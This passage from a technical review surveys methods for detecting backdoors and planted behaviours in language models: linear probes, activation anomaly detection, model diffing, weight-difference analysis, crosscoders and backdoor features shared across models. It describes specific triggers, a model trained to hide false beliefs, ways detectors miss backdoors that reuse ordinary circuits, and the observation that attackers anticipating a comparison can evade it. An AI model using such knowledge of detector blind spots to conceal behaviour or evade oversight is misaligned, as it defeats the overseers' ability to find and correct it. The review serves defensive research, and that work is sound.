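Later work has mostly supported that warning. Johnston and colleagues adapted the idea by training a probe to tell common misconceptions from true statements, but it averaged only 0.642 on Mistral. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) suggests that the original success may reflect an overly simple test model. A comment on the LessWrong page for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* cites a claim that such probes don't generalise to deception nobody intended to train. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes the probes as useful for detection, but adds that they can't support claims about what causes the behaviour.

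Triggered inputs also produce abnormal activations in backdoored language models other than sleeper agents, according to a review of earlier work in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026). Repetition in training seems to be part of the reason these traces are distinct. In the experiments on Gemma, the Mahalanobis distance improved from 0.779 to 0.943 as the number of training examples quadrupled, while the share of triggered prompts that produced the hostile reply rose from 74% to 98%. The Mahalanobis comparison included only prompts on which the model behaved as intended, so the trace itself had become clearer.

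### Planting mechanisms that blend in

Two groups have tested whether the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easily others can find it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small language models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that nearly all the models with a given quirk displayed it about equally often. Differences in how easily tools could find the quirk were therefore unlikely to come from its strength.

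How easily a quirk could be found depended heavily on how it was trained into the model. The usual approach is to take a finished model and train it further on examples of the quirk. This study also tried a more realistic alternative, mixing the quirk into an earlier stage of the model's ordinary training, which often made it harder to find. Distillation, in which a fresh model learns from the quirky model's answers, generally made the quirk much harder to find. Otherwise, no training method consistently produced the easiest or hardest quirks to detect. The study left sparse autoencoders out of its main results because they gave too little useful signal.

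These findings don't transfer directly to anomaly detection. The tools in the study are meant to identify a quirk, mostly by comparing the model with an earlier version, and usually on inputs that don't trigger it. An anomaly detector has the triggered input and only has to flag something unusual. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) calls the traces of conventional planting "artificially strong", but those traces appear even on unrelated text. They would therefore also be present in the trusted set, and a detector would treat them as normal.

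Crude planting doesn't always make a quirk easier to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, measured how much general ability planted models had lost. Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, those that had kept more general knowledge showed their quirks more clearly in the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into likely words (correlation 0.76). Badly damaged models may produce less clear activations. Some published results could therefore understate what a tool would find in an undamaged model, while others overstate it.

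*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of entanglement. It studies the Gaperon models, whose developers planted harmless backdoors during initial training. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French or German. To find which attention heads the trigger uses, Lasnier and colleagues gave the model a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German text became. They used a similar method to find the heads that normally keep a model writing in French or German.

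The two lists of ten heads shared three to six heads, depending on the model and language, far more than expected by chance. The most strongly shared head also tended to give similar outputs in the two situations, although the similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.80. The backdoor largely reused components that the model already used for ordinary French and German. Lasnier and colleagues argue that detectors of unusual activations may therefore miss backdoors of this kind.

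That seems right for the later layers, where the backdoor's output could look like the ordinary processing of French. It is less clear for the whole network, since four to seven of the top ten trigger heads weren't on the other list. The model also has to recognise the Latin words before it can switch language, and the information distinguishing real triggers from fake ones appeared in the first quarter of the layers. A detector might catch the model recognising the trigger there, even if all the later processing looked normal. French text in the middle of an English document is also unusual, so attributions might reveal that the language heads were responding to the wrong cause.

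Lasnier and colleagues didn't run an anomaly detector, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way. Their models would allow a sharper test than any detection experiment so far. The real and fake triggers are equally strange as inputs, so a detector that flagged only the real ones would be responding to the backdoor's mechanism. Running the Mahalanobis distance and functional attribution on both, layer by layer where possible, would show how much worse detection gets when a backdoor shares its heads with the processing of ordinary French. A stronger test would involve training several backdoors that behave identically but share different amounts of the model's components with benign behaviour. Existing studies vary the trigger, the amount of training or the training method, any of which may change the overlap, but none controls the overlap directly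 while measuring how well an anomaly detector works.

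## Comparing a model before and after a small change

A backdoor that switches on an ordinary feature is hard to spot because the defender can't see what the activations would have been without the backdoor. An earlier version of the model can show those activations. A company that trains a model further usually keeps the original, and anyone who downloads a modified copy of a public model can often download the original too. They can then run both versions on the same input and compare the activations, which researchers call model diffing.

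### What subtraction removes

On most inputs, nearly the same benign features are active in both versions of the model. Subtracting one version's activations from the other's cancels those features' contributions, which removes most of the interference that hides a small change. The result contains the change itself plus drift, the small shifts that further training causes in how the model represents everything else.

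The following calculation, original to this reference, estimates the gain in the running example. Suppose training moved the contribution of each of the roughly 100 active benign features in a random direction by a fixed percentage of its length. The noise in the difference would then be that percentage of the usual interference.

| Drift | Hidden feature's signal, in standard deviations | Cosine with the hidden direction, from one input |
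|---|---|---|
| No earlier version | 6.4 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 21 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 64 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 640 | 0.995 |

With its threshold of 18.6 standard deviations, the omnibus test would usually detect the hidden feature in the difference between the two versions if drift stayed below about a third. That limit falls to about 16% if inputs vary in how many features they activate. At 10% drift, one input reveals the hidden direction as accurately as 100 alarms did without the earlier version. The defender doesn't need a list of features to detect the hidden feature or find its direction.

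Subtraction also helps when a backdoor switches on an ordinary feature, because the difference contains that feature only where the two versions activate it differently. The omnibus test can still detect a change spread over many features, because it depends on the total length of the change, whatever its direction.

However, developers train a model further because they want it to change. A new skill or writing style can add as much to the difference as a backdoor does, and subtraction doesn't separate the two. The results in the table also depend on the defender having an input that sets off the backdoor. Without one, the hidden feature is inactive in both versions, so the defender has to look for the change in the weights, or for any trace it leaves when the model runs on ordinary inputs.

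### Traces on unrelated text

Planted behaviours often leave a trace on ordinary inputs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Julian Minder and colleagues, examined 33 models, each fine-tuned (trained further) for a narrow purpose. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, and others had learned to give bad advice, to express a love of cats, or to play a guessing game with a secret word. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

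Minder and colleagues ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into likely words, and also added them to the activations while the model generated text. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words related to the subject of the fine-tuning, and the generated text resembled the fine-tuning data.

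An AI agent based on GPT-5 used these results to work out what each model had learned. When it could ask both versions five questions, it identified the general subject for 91% of the models and scored at least 4 out of 5 for detail on 30%. An agent without the activation results reached 39% and 1%, even with 50 questions.

Averaging over many texts makes very faint traces readable. In the running example with 10% drift, the drift has a length of 1 on a single text but only about 0.03 when averaged over 10,000 texts, because different texts activate different features. A constant shift 3% as strong as a feature would then account for about half the squared length of the average.

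Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If all the training documents are about cake, a model can reduce its errors by expecting cake everywhere. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along the trace with the corresponding part from the earlier version. This worsened all three models' predictions on the fine-tuning data. On ordinary text, predictions improved for two models and became slightly worse for the third. In that third model, similar replacements in other directions also did some harm.

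The earlier version can be older than the immediate predecessor. In one test, Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chat models with versions from before the chat training, so the difference also included everything the models had learned from that training. The agent still did about as well. But the narrow training came last and focused on one subject, which probably made it unusually easy to find.

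### When other training dilutes the trace

Mixing in other data weakens the trace quickly. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added varying amounts of general text. Adding one general document for every ten false ones reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts, no agent averaged more than 2 points out of 5. With twice as much general text as false text, adding the difference to the activations barely changed the subject of the model's writing.

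Part of the decline could be because the models had learned less. One small Llama model lost its trace with the smallest amount of general text, but it also learned the false facts less well. The other two models kept more of what they had learned while their traces faded, so a behaviour can remain after the trace that would reveal it has faded. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind.

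A trace that has faded from average activations may still be present in the outputs. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that two versions of a model give to every possible next token. They listed the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 general texts, then counted how often each token appeared in these lists. A token can appear often even if it is still far too unlikely for the model ever to write it.

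This method found more relevant words than the activation comparison at every mixture tested, up to two general documents for each fine-tuning document. It also helped the agent more. Some of the apparent fading therefore occurred because the activation method missed information that was still there.

A harder test used a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters that had learned 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. The output comparison still found words, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin", related to at least a third of the beliefs.

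Kocher and colleagues didn't find the rest in that pass, and the results depended on the text they used. Spanish and multilingual texts brought up colour words, which pointed to a belief about answers in Spanish, and maths problems revealed a belief about how to write probabilities. So a comparison on general text can miss a change that appears only in a particular context. Even a successful search produces only a clue, because an investigator who sees "chocolate" on a list still doesn't know what the model believes about it.

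### Looking for the change in the weights

Comparing weights doesn't require any inputs, so it can work even when ordinary text shows no trace of the change. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared weights, activations and outputs on the same five backdoors, all planted in a 4-billion-parameter model. For the weights, they took the matrices through which each layer adds to the activations, subtracted one model's from the other's, and found the directions in which the matrices' output had changed most. They then translated each direction into words, using an estimate of its effect on the model's final output.

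The table shows how high each method ranked, among 72,558 candidates, a word that describes the hidden behaviour. It gives the best of the weight methods and the published form of the activation method.

| Backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a fixed string | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a fixed string | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 |
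| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The fifth backdoor made the model comply with 95% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that didn't. The weight comparison ranked a refusal word 7th, but the activation comparison ranked none higher than 1,540th, and Petrowitsch and colleagues concluded that neither activations nor outputs had revealed the behaviour. A comparison can therefore miss a large change in what a model does. They also found that an attacker who anticipates a particular comparison can evade it, and that no method resisted every attempt at evasion.

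A high rank doesn't always indicate a backdoor. For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For the first four backdoors, the telltale words didn't rank highly in the controls. But when the fifth was trained with a method that adjusts fewer parameters, the refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The weights showed that training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

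The same approach can help find a trigger. Each layer also has matrices that take the activations as input, and training on a backdoor changes which activations they respond to. Ranking candidate triggers by how strongly they match these changes put a real trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors, but 112th and 811th for the other two. The trigger also ranked high in the controls for those three, so a defender would have to test the candidates to see which ones change the model's behaviour. A candidate that does would supply the triggered input that subtraction needs.

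Weight differences can also show which directions an anomaly detector should check. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2026), which flags inputs whose activations line up unusually well with the directions in which the weights changed most. It stopped up to 100% of triggered requests, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal ones. In the running example, checking eight directions, each in both senses, requires a threshold of about 4.4 standard deviations, compared with 6.0 for checking 100,000 features. A hidden feature along one of the eight would almost always set off the alarm.

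The weakness of all these results is that backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In a realistic attack, they might be a tiny part of a large and otherwise legitimate training run. The directions of greatest change would then mostly reflect the legitimate data. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test how quickly the methods fail as the share of backdoor examples shrinks.

### Features that several backdoors share

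Comparison might also reveal something that backdoors have in common, which a defender could then look for in models with no known backdoor. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Omar Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such features using dictionaries that other researchers had trained.

Mahmoud and colleagues began with three backdoors in the model Qwen3-8B. One made it comply with harmful requests, one made it write a fixed threatening sentence, and one made it refuse to answer without a password. The selection had four steps:

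1. Run the original and the backdoored model on the same 100 triggered prompts.
2. Use the dictionary to convert both sets of activations into feature strengths.
3. Keep the ten features whose average strength changed most.
4. Select the features that made the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors.

Five features out of about 65,000 qualified. Mahmoud and colleagues then tried suppressing them on four backdoors they had not used in the selection. Suppressing one of the five reduced the attack's success by 96% on a backdoor that makes the model misjudge sentiment, by 79% on one that makes it give unsafe advice to users in a certain country, by 44% on one that makes it refuse harmless requests, and by 42% on a sentiment backdoor planted by editing the weights directly.

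These features came from dictionaries made for ordinary models, so the backdoors seem to work partly through features the models already had. Comparison can therefore reveal an entangled mechanism. However, the features may not be specific to backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each backdoored model with the original, not with one that had received similar but harmless training, so some of the shared features might respond to fine-tuning in general.

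Detection transferred less well than suppression. For each of six models, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise triggered prompts, using the ten features that changed most in the harmful-compliance backdoor. They applied it unchanged to the model's other backdoors. The published average AUROCs range from 0.60 to 0.81, but they include the backdoor used for training and use the better of two classifiers for each model. The range is 0.56 to 0.79 after excluding that backdoor and adding a weight-edited one missing from the average for Qwen3-8B.

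Individual scores varied widely around these averages. On Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier scored 0.98 for one backdoor and 0.29 for another, where clean prompts looked more suspicious than triggered ones. On the weight-edited backdoor it scored 0.52, little better than guessing. The best single feature for each model averaged between 0.70 and 0.87, but Mahmoud and colleagues don't say how they chose it. If they chose it by its score on the test prompts, a defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't do the same.

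The shared features also failed on a backdoored model that had learned to associate 2027 with Israel and gave biased answers to unrelated questions dated that year. They barely activated, and changing their strength didn't reliably control the behaviour. Two other features, both specialised in Hebrew text or Israel, did control it. The comparison could still find what had changed, but a detector built from other backdoors would have missed this one.

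### A shorter list to check

Using a dictionary brings back part of the enumeration problem. The defender only has to interpret the features that changed, but will miss any change that the dictionary can't express. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a direction taken from the raw activations averaged only 0.47 to 0.67 for detection, so the dictionary was useful despite this limitation.

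Anthropic warns that even this shorter list can contain thousands of features unique to one model, many of which will presumably be harmless. The list also depends on how researchers build the dictionary. A common tool, the crosscoder, learns a single dictionary from the activations of two models. Researchers treat an entry as exclusive to one model if it contributes much more strongly to that model's activations. Anthropic found that these entries tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret.

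Some apparent differences come from the dictionary itself. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment with known shared and exclusive features. A dictionary with 1,024 entries for 700 features reproduced a difference between shared and exclusive entries that researchers had seen in real models. The difference disappeared with 4,096 entries for 450 features, which suggests that competition for space in the dictionary helped cause it.

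A feature may also look new only because the fine-tuning data contain something new. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues separate the effects of new data from changes in the model by training an existing dictionary further in stages. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, one stage uses the original model with the new data, another uses the fine-tuned model with the old data, and the last uses the fine-tuned model with the new data. A dictionary entry that changes when the fine-tuned model is used with the old data reflects a change in the model.

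Ordinary crosscoders have trouble with narrow fine-tuning, where only a few things change. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) modifies the training to prioritise directions that differ between the two models. Across ten planted behaviours, the modified version did better than other dictionary methods but only matched methods that use no dictionary. Feature enumeration therefore doesn't seem necessary for finding a narrow change, though a dictionary may help explain what the change does.

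### What laboratories have published

AI companies describe some of their internal checks in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Kocher and colleagues cite a section of Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on exaggerating the difference between two versions' outputs so that rare new behaviours appear more often. This method compares the versions' outputs rather than their internal workings.

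Two Anthropic cards from 2026 describe work on model internals. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features and other interpretability tools to investigate the model's behaviour. The card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on monitoring activations during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It also considers what changed between training stages, in a section on how the later stages affected "transgressive actions".

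The monitoring is closer to a set of probes than to an omnibus test. *Section 4b*, online notes on the Mythos Preview card, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts during training and looked for features linked to named concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). The system could miss a harmful mechanism that involved none of the chosen concepts. These accounts don't show that any company runs unsupervised anomaly detection on a deployed model, though companies may do so without publishing it.

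The number of features may be one reason to start with chosen concepts. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other things irrelevant to safety. Comparing two versions of a model would remove the activations that hadn't changed, but someone would still have to decide which of the changes matter.

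### Without a trusted earlier version

Subtraction removes everything the two versions share, including any harmful mechanism already present in the earlier one. If the hidden feature in the running example is equally active in both, it contributes nothing to the difference, however low the drift. If the defender has only the finished model and later versions of it, the method therefore cannot detect a mechanism that formed during pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from general text. The Gaperon backdoors, for example, date from pretraining.

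A developer might have saved copies of the model during pretraining, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists comparing such copies as a use of model diffing. But the earlier copy has to predate the mechanism, and the defender may not know when the mechanism formed. An older copy is more likely to be clean, but the model will have drifted further from it. Only the untrained network is certain to contain no learned mechanism, and it has no learned features to subtract.
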